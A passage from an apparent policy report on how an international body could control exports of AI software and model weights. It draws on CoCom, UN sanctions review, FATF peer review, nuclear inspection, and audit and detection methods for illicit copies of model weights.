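The refusal rate makes CoCom look more lenient than it was. Only 31 requests were refused in 1977, but companies had little reason to apply for sales that were sure to be rejected, and they could withdraw a request that ran into trouble. In 1976 the 36 withdrawn requests were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of approved sales, though some companies may have withdrawn because they lost their customers.

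The United States objected in 30 of CoCom's 31 refusals in 1977. It also caused most of the delay. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and then weekly extensions if the requesting government agreed. In Washington, five departments examined each case with advice from the CIA, and a disagreement could go up through two more levels of officials. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, studied 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American officials did not know the deadlines existed.

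Foreign companies suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors. French officials complained more broadly that members blocked exports of products until they could make them themselves. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States used the process for unfair commercial advantage and found none. But it reported that smaller members often asked industry advisers to assess other countries' requests, which gave those advisers a view of their competitors' business even after officials had removed confidential details.

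A CoCom member whose request for an exception was refused could invoke its national interest and export anyway. Members did this only about 12 times in 30 years, according to a State Department official. More often, they kept difficult cases out of CoCom. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it raised the matter with other governments at the highest political level instead. Members also ruled out exceptions for political reasons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they adopted a policy of allowing none for embargoed goods bound for the Soviet Union, however harmless the sale.

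### Two UN bodies that reviewed individual sales

The UN Security Council later set up two systems for reviewing sales to a single country. From 1996 the oil-for-food programme let Iraq, then under a general embargo, sell oil and spend the proceeds on civilian goods. A sanctions committee of all 15 Council members reviewed many of the contracts, and any member could put a contract on hold indefinitely. By the spring of 2002, contracts worth about $5 billion were on hold.

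In May 2002 the Council changed the default through Resolution 1409. It adopted a Goods Review List, more than 300 pages long, of items with possible military uses. A supplier's government or a UN agency sent each contract to the UN office that ran the programme, and weapons inspectors and nuclear experts had ten working days to check it against the list. If they found no listed items, the sale could go ahead without the committee's approval. If they found one, the supplier could remove or replace it, or ask the committee to consider the contract. An applicant could also seek reconsideration.

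This let the diplomats spend their time on the contracts that might matter, and most of the old backlog could go through the same check. The system had been running for less than a year when the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, which left little time to see how well it worked. The Council lifted the civilian embargo that May, and the programme closed in November, after delivering goods worth about $31 billion.

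The programme also shows that a technical review can miss fraud. A UN-commissioned inquiry led by Paul Volcker reported in 2005 that 2,253 companies had paid the Iraqi government kickbacks on humanitarian contracts. Specialists who check whether a pump could help make chemical weapons may not notice that its price is 10% too high. A software body that examined only a model's technical abilities could also miss a false buyer or a sham contract.

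The second system began in January 2016 under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran. States needed the Council's approval for each sale to Iran of listed nuclear-related goods and technology, including software. The seller's government submitted a proposal describing the item, the end user and the intended use. A working group of the states in the deal, coordinated by the EU, normally had 20 working days to review the proposal and could take up to 30.

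The group recommended approval if nobody objected within 30 working days. If somebody did object, two participants could refer the case to the deal's main commission, which had ten working days to reach consensus. The Council then had five working days to object to a favourable recommendation. Sellers therefore knew roughly how long the slowest case could take, unlike applicants to CoCom.

Governments sent this procurement channel only about 50 proposals in its first several years, and most succeeded. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, so many companies would not sell to Iran even with UN approval. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions, which by their account ended the channel on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected that step but considered Resolution 2231 expired as of 18 October, which would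 also have ended the channel. The channel handled too few proposals to be a good test of whether its deadlines could be met with a heavier caseload.

### The exemption for India

A group can also make an exception for a state. The Nuclear Suppliers Group normally requires a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all its nuclear activities under international inspection. India had nuclear weapons and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could not meet that condition. In 2008 the United States asked the group to waive the condition for India. The group then had 45 members and decided by consensus.

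A first meeting in August failed because several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted conditions. The group reached agreement on 6 September, after the text was changed and India said publicly that it would keep its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Members could now sell India nuclear items for peaceful use in civilian facilities under inspection. They agreed to tell one another about approved transfers and to consult if necessary.

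The exemption had no expiry date and no clause ending it automatically after another nuclear test. Supporters argued that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that it rewarded a country that had stayed outside the treaty, and that other countries would ask for the same. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty. However, China justified the sale by citing an older agreement rather than India's exemption.

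Exempting a country takes far less work than approving sales one at a time, and may be sensible for ordinary software. But members lose the chance to review each buyer, and if decisions require consensus, a single member friendly to the exempted country can block the exemption's withdrawal. A software body should give such exemptions an end date, so that they lapse unless members agree to renew them.

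### Choices for a software body

Only a few items justify a joint procedure. Most listed software could stay under national licensing, with members notifying each other after an export. Notice afterwards takes little work and leaves a record, and if a member makes a mistake with a minor program, the others can press it to do better next time. Members should agree before any transfer of the weights of a model that could help disable a power grid, because the buyer keeps the copy and the transfer can't be undone. CoCom's separation of national discretion from full review is a reasonable model, though the members would have to write down which exports belong in each category.

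They would also have to decide how to treat a request that a member doesn't answer. If an unanswered request fails, a government can block a rival's sale without giving a reason or even admitting that it objects. If it succeeds, a dangerous export may go through because an official was on holiday. The Iranian procedure offers a way to limit both risks. A member that says nothing by the deadline could count as agreeing, but no approval would take effect until the body's technical staff had finished their report. A government then couldn't block a sale by staying silent, and the weights couldn't be released without a technical review.

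The criteria need to cover more than the software. American officials reviewing CoCom cases considered the item's technical specifications, the end use, the end user and whether the buyer could get something similar elsewhere. For model weights, the body should also consider whether the customer needs a copy. Access to a model on the developer's servers might meet that need, and the developer could cut off a customer who misused it. Anyone who requests the weights themselves should explain why hosted access would not be enough.

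Applicants should be able to appeal on facts. If the staff misunderstood what a model can do, different specialists could review the decision within two weeks, using new test results. An appeal against a government's judgment that a buyer is too dangerous would be harder to hear, because the evidence may come from intelligence that the government will not share. Members could keep something like CoCom's national-interest exception for extreme cases, but it would be more harmful for model weights than for machine tools, because one exported copy could supply every later buyer.

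Conflicts of interest are unavoidable, because the governments with the most expertise in AI also have the largest AI companies. Barring them from decisions would leave those decisions to the members who know least. A more practical rule would require each objection to state a security reason in writing and disclose whether a company in the objecting country sells a competing product. A permanent technical staff would help smaller members avoid relying on industry advisers. The National Academies panel also suggested keeping a file of precedents and publishing anonymised decisions after about six months. Members could use these records to see whether a government objected to a product only until its own companies could sell it.

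### How many people the work would take

Suppose a body received 1,000 requests a year, slightly fewer than CoCom received in 1977. The shares and working times below are assumptions, chosen to show how the total working time depends on the difficult cases.

| Type of request | Number a year | Staff days for each | Total staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as an update for a known buyer | 700 | 1.5 | 1,050 |
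| Needs a technical assessment | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |
| New or contested, including tests of a model | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| All requests | 1,000 | | 4,550 |

If each specialist spent 200 days a year on cases, the body would need about 23 specialists. One manager or support worker for every three specialists would bring the total staff to about 31. CoCom had a staff of about 30 for all its work, but it left technical assessment to governments. If new or contested requests rose from 50 to 150 and routine ones fell to 600, the body would need 37 specialists and a total staff of about 49.

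The members would have more work than the central staff. If all 42 Wassenaar states spent only half a day on each request, they would use 21,000 working days a year, equivalent to 105 full-time officials. Letting the central staff decide the 700 routine requests would reduce this to about 32 officials. Many small states would still have nobody who could judge an AI model in half a day, so most answers would probably come from a handful of governments.

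## Monitoring whether members and exporters comply

An agreement on software exports can fail because a member government does not apply the controls, or because a company evades controls that its government does apply. A reviewer can judge a government by its laws, its licensing records and the number of investigators it employs. Catching a company is harder, because someone has to discover that a copy of a file left the country, perhaps months earlier, when the company still has the original.

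### What Wassenaar's members report

Wassenaar's members tell one another about their exports, but nobody assesses their laws or how well they enforce them. Every six months they exchange information on arms deliveries to non-members in eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms, according to the Arms Control Association, a US non-profit. The association calls these exchanges voluntary, while the Wassenaar Arrangement says its members must report certain dual-use transfers and refusals. Both descriptions are defensible because the commitment to report is political, and a member that ignores it breaks no law.

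Some of the information comes from exporters. American companies send their Wassenaar reports to BIS by 1 August for the first half of the year and by 1 February for the second. A government can therefore report accurately on every export it knows about and still miss those that nobody sought permission for. It also can't refuse applications that exporters never make, so a short list of refusals may mean that exporters are careful or that they don't bother to apply.

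Outsiders see none of these reports. The EU is more open, as the European Commission (2025) publishes aggregated data on dual-use controls. But its January 2025 report covered 2022 and 2023, and readers can't tell from EU-wide totals which government is lax. Wassenaar also reviews its own work every four years, according to NTI, but the review covers how the organisation functions, not how each member behaves.

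### The UN's matrices

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, partly through export controls. It therefore binds China and Israel, which are outside Wassenaar, but it does not cover software unrelated to such weapons.

The 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's members, keeps a matrix for each country, a table with a field for each element of the resolution. The Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains that a group of experts drafts the matrix, mainly from the country's reports and other official information. The country can comment on the matrix, and the Committee publishes it only if the country consents.

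An "X" in a matrix field means the experts found evidence of a relevant measure, but not necessarily that the country has met its obligation. A question mark means the laws the country cited may be irrelevant or incomplete, and a blank means too little information is available. The Committee states that the matrices are "not a tool for measuring compliance". They are more useful for finding out which countries need help drafting a law.

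By March 2026, 185 countries had submitted a first report, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The other eight UN members had not. These figures measure participation. Many countries have passed relevant laws since 2004, but a matrix can't show whether they did so because of the resolution, and a new "X" may only mean that the Committee has just learned of an old law.

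The Committee also has few people for the job. Its expert group should have nine members but had six in March 2026, or one for every 32 countries. The experts' proposals need the Committee's approval, which any member can block. The United States complained in November 2025 that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia maintains that the experts should work under the Committee's strict direction.

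The 1540 Committee must complete a full review of the resolution's implementation by December 2027. The *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that the Committee had begun updating the matrices and had asked countries for new information by the end of May 2026. In autumn 2025 the Committee approved a voluntary reference guide on export controls.

### Peer review with public consequences

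The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts much more pressure on governments. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Like Wassenaar, it has about 40 members and no founding treaty.

In a FATF review, a team of officials from other countries, supported by the secretariat, compares a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations, then visits for about two weeks to judge whether the laws work. The team interviews banks and prosecutors and asks for figures on investigations, convictions and confiscated money. The country comments on the draft report, the FATF's members discuss and adopt it, and the FATF publishes it in full, with separate ratings for the laws and for their effectiveness.

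The FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and give it an action plan with deadlines. Monaco joined the list in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). Two years later the FATF gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but the country still had to pass an on-site assessment, as Tanti (2026) reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*. It left the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On the same day the FATF warned Vietnam about its slow reforms, according to Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

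Most of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) carries a US Treasury bureau's notice telling American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies. A separate list names Iran, North Korea and Burma as high-risk, and the FATF calls for countermeasures against the first two. Customers in a listed country can expect more questions from banks and slower payments. IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

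There is fairly good evidence that listing countries changes their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF required. By the FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But countries did much worse on effectiveness, and a government that mainly wants to leave the list may pass a law and do little to enforce it.

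| | Wassenaar reports | Resolution 1540 matrices | FATF reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Each member, about its own exports | UN experts, mainly from the country's own reports | Officials from other countries, after a visit |
| What outsiders can read | Nothing | The matrix, if the country consents | The full report, the ratings and both lists |
| Evidence that countries changed their laws | None in public | Many new laws, but the cause is unclear | Listed countries acted faster |

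A software body could copy much of the FATF's method. In *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) examined whether American allies could match US controls on chips and AI. The allies often lacked equivalents to certain American legal tools, but most could control some advanced chips that no supplier regime had listed. A lack of legal authority therefore did not fully explain why an ally's controls were weaker. Allen and Goldston also point to enforcement capacity and willingness to act, so the software body's reviewers should look at all three.

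Reviewers could check a country's legal authority by reading its statute and noting when each list entry took effect. They could measure capacity by counting the staff able to examine a company's servers and by sending every national authority the same hypothetical AI model to classify. Willingness is harder to measure, but a country that has a large software industry and has not audited any company in three years probably lacks it.

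The FATF's public lists would be harder to copy. Thousands of banks react to a listing without waiting for their governments, but exporters have no similar reason to avoid a country with weak export controls and might even move there. Other members would have to put pressure on the listed country themselves, for instance by reviewing license applications for exports to it more carefully.

They would also need a rule that prevents a country from blocking its own review. When the FATF decided to grey-list Pakistan in 2018, press reports said that Turkey still objected but that one objection was not enough to stop the decision. Under Wassenaar's consensus rule, a single objection would have stopped it.

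### Why an unlicensed copy is hard to find

Even a government with good laws and capable staff may miss an illegal software export, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the copy does not pass through customs. A stocktake can show that a machine tool is missing from a factory, but not that someone has copied a file.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in about 2.2 hours, or an employee could carry it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

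If the company limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the same file would take more than nine days to leave, which would give staff time to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such limits, along with identity checks on people with privileged access and a way to revoke that access quickly.

These measures depend on the company's cooperation. They work against a thief or a dishonest employee, but a company that has decided to export illegally can switch them off. A monitoring body would therefore need evidence that is not fully under the company's control.

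Monitoring should start with access logs that record which accounts read a model's weights, when they did so and how much data left the network. An auditor can compare the log with the company's licences and ask about any foreign transfer that lacks one. A dishonest company could delete incriminating entries, so the rules should require it to send a copy of each entry immediately to a store that its staff can't alter. Even then, the log covers only the systems that the company has connected to it.

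Company audits go further, because an auditor could ask to see every place where a copy of the weights exists, interview the engineers who moved them, and check whether former employees still have access. Many breaches will be careless mistakes that ordinary auditors can find, such as a shared folder that a foreign subsidiary can open.

Digital forensics is more useful once investigators suspect a violation. Specialists can recover deleted files from a disk and look for traces of transfers. They can also compute a file's hash, a short code derived from its contents, and compare it with the hash of the controlled model. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes it. Comparing the weights themselves is more reliable, because a little further training leaves most of them close to their old values. This comparison requires the suspect file, which may be on a server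 in a country that won't cooperate.

Whistleblowers can reveal transfers that left no usable record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but notes that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knows about an illegal export independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 88% with 20 people but only 27% with three. Copying a model could take just two or three engineers, far fewer than the hundreds of workers a secret weapons factory needs.

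### Following the chips instead

A stolen or illegally exported model still needs chips to run on, and chips are physical objects with serial numbers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten ways to check on exported chips, and they think governments or companies could introduce all ten within about a year.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of the method. It does not work while chips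 are in transit or in a warehouse, and a smuggler who gained control of one of the servers could fake the measurements.

An authority could also pick chips at random and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. An owner that had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. This check would be pointless for software, because a company could hand over one copy and keep others.

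On-site inspection is better established, but determined smugglers can prepare for it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly replaced servers they had already shipped illegally to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted beforehand and confirm that the equipment works.

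Chip monitoring can help show whether someone is assembling the computing power to train a large model. It is much less likely to reveal a single stolen copy, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold the trillion-weight model above, with some room for working data. A small hacking team could therefore run a stolen model without breaking even this strict limit.

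Finding the chips also does not show which model they are running. The owner of a legal data centre could load stolen weights alongside dozens of legitimate models, and inspectors who counted the servers would find nothing wrong.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can do

Proposals for AI monitoring often refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the agency's methods as accounting for declared material, on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery.

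Nuclear safeguards are based on material accounting. A plant declares how much uranium it receives, processes and ships, and inspectors measure what is there. If the quantities don't match, either someone has made a mistake or some uranium is missing. Inspectors also use environmental sampling to check for undeclared work. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles on surfaces, which inspectors can collect with a cloth, sometimes years later.

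States with an Additional Protocol in force also report their exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials to the IAEA every quarter, including the quantity and where the recipient intends to use them. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details, and inspectors can investigate any report that the state does not confirm.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared chemical plants and investigates alleged use of chemical weapons. It can also carry out a challenge inspection, in which one member demands a search of any site in another. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may have as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, but it then has up to 108 hours before it must give access to the site. A state could rarely dismantle a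 chemical plant and remove every trace in those five days, but it could easily copy a model elsewhere and wipe the disks. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because requesting one is such a serious accusation.

| Method | Why it works for nuclear or chemical material | Closest equivalent for software |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Diverted material leaves a shortfall | None, because copying leaves nothing missing |
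| Environmental sampling | Particles can remain for years | None; logs help, but their owner may delete them |
| Seals and cameras | Moving heavy or sealed items attracts attention | Sealed servers and devices that record network traffic |
| Matching export and import reports | Both governments know about a lawful shipment | The same reports, but only for licensed transfers |
| Short-notice inspection | A plant can't disappear in a few days | Inspection of data centres, though files can vanish in minutes |

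Matching reports would be worth adopting for model weights too. If Britain licensed the transfer of a model to a Japanese company, both governments could report the file's hash, the servers that held it and the date by which the company had to delete it. Inspectors could check whether the copy was still on those servers. The reports would not uncover transfers that neither government knew about, but they would show whether importers were keeping their promises.

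Even nuclear inspectors have missed large programmes. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it relied on inspecting individual facilities. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country when deciding what to check. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A software body should therefore have a formal way to receive tips from intelligence agencies, researchers and employees, and enough staff to follow them up.

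The IAEA also can't punish anyone. As Wasil and colleagues explain, its inspectors report to the Board of Governors, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council.

### Which AI checks are ready

Research on verifying AI agreements has advanced quickly since 2025, but most of it covers rules other than export controls. Baker and colleagues, for instance, consider how to oversee the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. An operation of that size is much harder to hide than a file transfer, so their more optimistic findings may not apply to exports.

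Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using these with little preparation. The other three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

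*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concludes that inspectors could visit data centres today, but that the work is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper says the most demanding form of audit, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that verifying many AI agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. It also lists securing model weights against theft among the measures that need to start early. This may be the most urgent measure for export controls, since nobody can recall leaked weights.

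Of the existing proposals, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) comes closest to what an export-control body needs. It outlines a gateway that would capture and process all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that parties that don't trust each other could check it later. If the gateway worked, a company would find it hard to send a terabyte of weights abroad and deny it afterwards. But the design is still schematic, and the gateway would miss a drive carried out by hand or a copy kept at an undeclared site.

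For the next few years, the realistic system combines tamper-resistant logs, audits, protected whistleblowers and occasional inspections. It would catch careless companies and some dishonest ones. A government helping its own company evade the controls could probably hide at least one transfer from it.

### How many audits are enough

No authority can audit every software exporter, so it has to choose a sample. If a fraction p of exporters are in breach and an audit detects a breach with probability d, the chance that n random audits find at least one is

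1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

If 5% of exporters are in breach and an audit always detects a breach, 59 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. That number is manageable, and it is the same for 5,000 exporters as for 50,000. With only 100 exporters, five of them in breach, 45 audits would be enough.

But an auditor looking for a copied file will often miss it. If audits detect only half of the breaches, 59 audits give a 78% chance of finding at least one breach, and a 95% chance requires 119 audits.

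| Exporters in breach | Chance that an audit detects a breach | Chance that 59 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 5% | 20% | 45% | 299 |
| 1% | 100% | 45% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 26% | 598 |

If each audit took four people ten working days, 59 audits a year would take 2,360 staff days, or about 12 full-time auditors working 200 days each. Doubling the number of audits would double the staff needed. It may be cheaper to improve the detection rate, for example by requiring companies to keep better logs.

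A small number of random audits can help estimate how common breaches are, but will catch few of the exporters responsible. If 500 out of 10,000 exporters were in breach, 59 audits that never miss a breach would find about three of them on average. If those 59 audits find nothing, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of exporters are in breach. If audits detect only half of the breaches, the authority can only be 95% confident that the share is below about 10%.

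The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding hidden copies. But a method of hiding copies that defeats one audit may defeat every audit of the same kind, in which case repeating the audit won't help. Authorities can't know d without testing their auditors, so they should plant a few unlicensed copies, with the company's permission, and count how many the auditors find.

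Each year, the authority should audit every company that holds any of the most capable AI models, because only a few companies do and one missed export could be disastrous. It should audit all other companies at random.

Governments may not have the auditors they need. Avellar and Grunewald report that BIS struggles to carry out its existing checks because its budget is relatively small and its technology is outdated. They suggest that BIS could accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. If exporters chose and paid these auditors, strict auditors might lose customers. The authority should assign auditors to companies, pay them from a common fund, and have its own staff repeat a few of the audits.

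### How the UN lost its North Korea monitors

Monitors can also lose their jobs because of what they might find. In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts to help monitor its sanctions on North Korea. Its eight specialists studied shipping records and satellite images, questioned governments and companies about suspected breaches, and reported to the Council twice a year. They could not compel answers, but the Council urged all countries to cooperate with them.

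The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, so any permanent member could end it with a veto. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions. The panel had also been investigating reports that Russia was getting weapons from North Korea in breach of those sanctions.

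The panel's mandate expired on 30 April 2024. The sanctions and the committee of Council members that oversees them remained in place, but the UN no longer had a team of specialists to investigate breaches.

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It can pool its members' intelligence, investigate and publish, and Russia can't veto its work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The old panel would have had difficulty agreeing on such a report because it included a Russian expert. The second report, in October 2025, covered North Korea's hacking and its use of IT workers abroad.

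The team has less authority than the panel had. The Council has not asked other countries to cooperate with the team, and its reports do not have the standing of UN documents. Its eleven members are the United States and its allies, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings as one side's accusations. The team cannot add anyone to the UN sanctions list, though its members can use its findings when they impose their own sanctions.

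A software body could protect its monitors by giving them a budget fixed for several years and a mandate that lasts until a majority votes to end it. A member under investigation should have no vote on whether to publish the findings. Wassenaar would need consensus to adopt any of these rules. Some of its members could start without the others, as the eleven countries did, and audit their own exporters to a common standard. They would have no right to inspect companies in member countries that refused to join, so they would have to rely on intelligence, leaks and whatever those companies' customers would tell them.

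## Settling disputes between members

Even if monitors establish that a program went abroad, the governments involved can still disagree about whether anyone broke a promise. A body that controlled software exports would probably face four kinds of dispute.

Members in an undercut dispute agree that one refused a sale and another made one, so they argue about whether the two transactions were really the same.

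A complaint about lax licensing concerns a pattern of decisions. According to GAO's *Nonproliferation*, a 2002 study of the supplier regimes by Congress's auditors, Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no export controls on dual-use items until June 2000. The United States faced a similar complaint after it announced in January 2002 that it would require licences for computers sold to countries such as China, India and Russia only if they exceeded 190,000 million theoretical operations a second. Wassenaar's limit was 28,000 million, and several members accused the United States of acting alone. That September, members raised the common limit to the American figure. This presumably ended the argument, but it rewarded the country that had moved first.

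A member may also suspect that a control is meant to protect another country's industry, as French officials did in CoCom. This is hard to prove, because a government can have a real security concern and also want to help a major domestic company.

Finally, a state outside the group may object to being refused. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) notes such criticism from developing states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) acknowledges it in its account of itself, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Outsiders complain that the group wants to deprive them of nuclear technology, and that it imposes rules they had no part in making. The NSG replies that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection, which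 answers the first complaint better than the second.

### How a refusal reaches the other members

Members of supplier regimes try to prevent undercuts by sending one another denial notices, which report the license applications they have refused. Licensing officers should compare new applications with the notices on file, and a match triggers the regime's undercut rule.

For items in its two sensitive annexes, the Wassenaar Arrangement suggests that a refusal notice name the buyer, any agents, the stated end use and the reason for refusal. For everything else, it suggests only the destination country, the item, the quantities and the reason. So an officer who reads that another member refused three licences for a program to a certain country can't tell whether a new application involves the same buyer.

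Notices have also arrived late. GAO found that Wassenaar's members sent them on schedule only about 36% of the time between 1997 and 2001. The secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete, and most members have since gained an electronic system, so the figure may be much better today. But the chair of one regime thought that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another supplier. A tighter deadline is possible. A rule in the EU's sanctions on Russia, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 6a* (2023), gives member states two weeks to report a refusal.

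Some refusals never produce a notice. Depending on the regime, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a refusal. Some may have received few applications, but Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences that officials expected to refuse. The United States failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 refusals between 1996 and 2002. It argued that its reasons for refusing were unrelated to chemical and biological weapons, but the group's secretariat disagreed.

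### Consulting first or reporting afterwards

If one member has refused a sale, three of the regimes expect other members to consult it before approving a similar one. Wassenaar asks them only to report the approval afterwards. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for the US Congress, describes Wassenaar as requiring consultation before approval, but Wassenaar's Initial Elements contain no such duty.

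| Regime | Before approving the sale | After approving it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Consult the government that issued the notice | No general duty to report |
| Australia Group | Consult, unless the refusal has expired or its government has withdrawn it | No general duty to report |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Consult before even considering the export | No general duty to report |
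| Wassenaar, sensitive annexes only | Nothing | Tell all members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, if the refusal was in the last three years |

The public texts of the three consulting regimes set no time limit for the consultation and leave the final decision with the exporting government. MTCR members handle questions about compliance bilaterally.

The consultation rule applies only if the two sales are alike. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) defines "essentially identical" as the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance sold to the same consignee. The definition doesn't mention software. Two AI models from different companies never have the same weights, so a software body would have to compare what they can do. It would also have to treat a buyer's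 subsidiaries and agents as the same buyer, because a buyer could otherwise avoid the rule by quickly setting up a new company.

A second gap matters more for software than for chemicals. The Australia Group's rule does not cover refusals under catch-all controls. According to BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs*, the missile regime's rule does not cover them either, though many countries take such refusals into account. A government facing a dangerous new model would probably use a catch-all control first, and its allies would then have no duty to consult it before selling something equivalent.

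The NSG gives refusals some weight beyond the sale in question. Under a text that EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, reproduces, suppliers should show particular restraint in sensitive transfers to a state if more than one member has active denial notices against entities there. That would help against a buyer who asks for a slightly different product each time.

Nobody can easily check whether members keep the rule. In 2002 the three consulting regimes did not share information on approved licences, partly because members worried about commercial secrets. A State Department official told GAO that sharing it was unnecessary because members were "self-policing". Wassenaar collects data on approvals for its sensitive items, but in half-yearly totals that don't name buyers.

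### One sale under both rules

Suppose Italy refuses on 1 March to license the phone-hacking tool because it believes the foreign police force will spy on journalists. The buyer then approaches a South Korean company with a very similar product. Assume that members have put such tools in the sensitive annex, since otherwise Wassenaar's rule on undercuts would not apply.

Under Wassenaar's rule, Italy has until 30 April to report its refusal. South Korea, unaware of the refusal, approves its company's sale on 10 April, and the police download the tool the same day. South Korea then has until 9 June to report the undercut. By then, 100 days have passed since Italy's refusal, the police have had the tool for two months, and both governments have met their commitments. Even if Italy had sent its notice on 2 March, South Korea could still have approved the sale and waited until June to report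 it.

Under a consultation rule, a notice on 2 March would oblige South Korea to speak to Italy before deciding on the sale. Italy could explain what it knows about the police force. South Korea might then refuse the sale, impose conditions, or decide that Italy was wrong and approve it anyway. Italy would have no veto, but it could make its case before the download, when it could still affect the outcome.

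However, the consultation rule would achieve nothing if Italy sent its notice on 30 April, because South Korea would already have approved the sale with no refusal on file. For software, the deadline for the notice is therefore at least as important as the duty to consult. Two days would be reasonable for a short electronic form. The consultation also needs a time limit, say ten working days, during which South Korea could not approve the sale. Without a limit, Italy could hold up a competitor by prolonging the consultation indefinitely.

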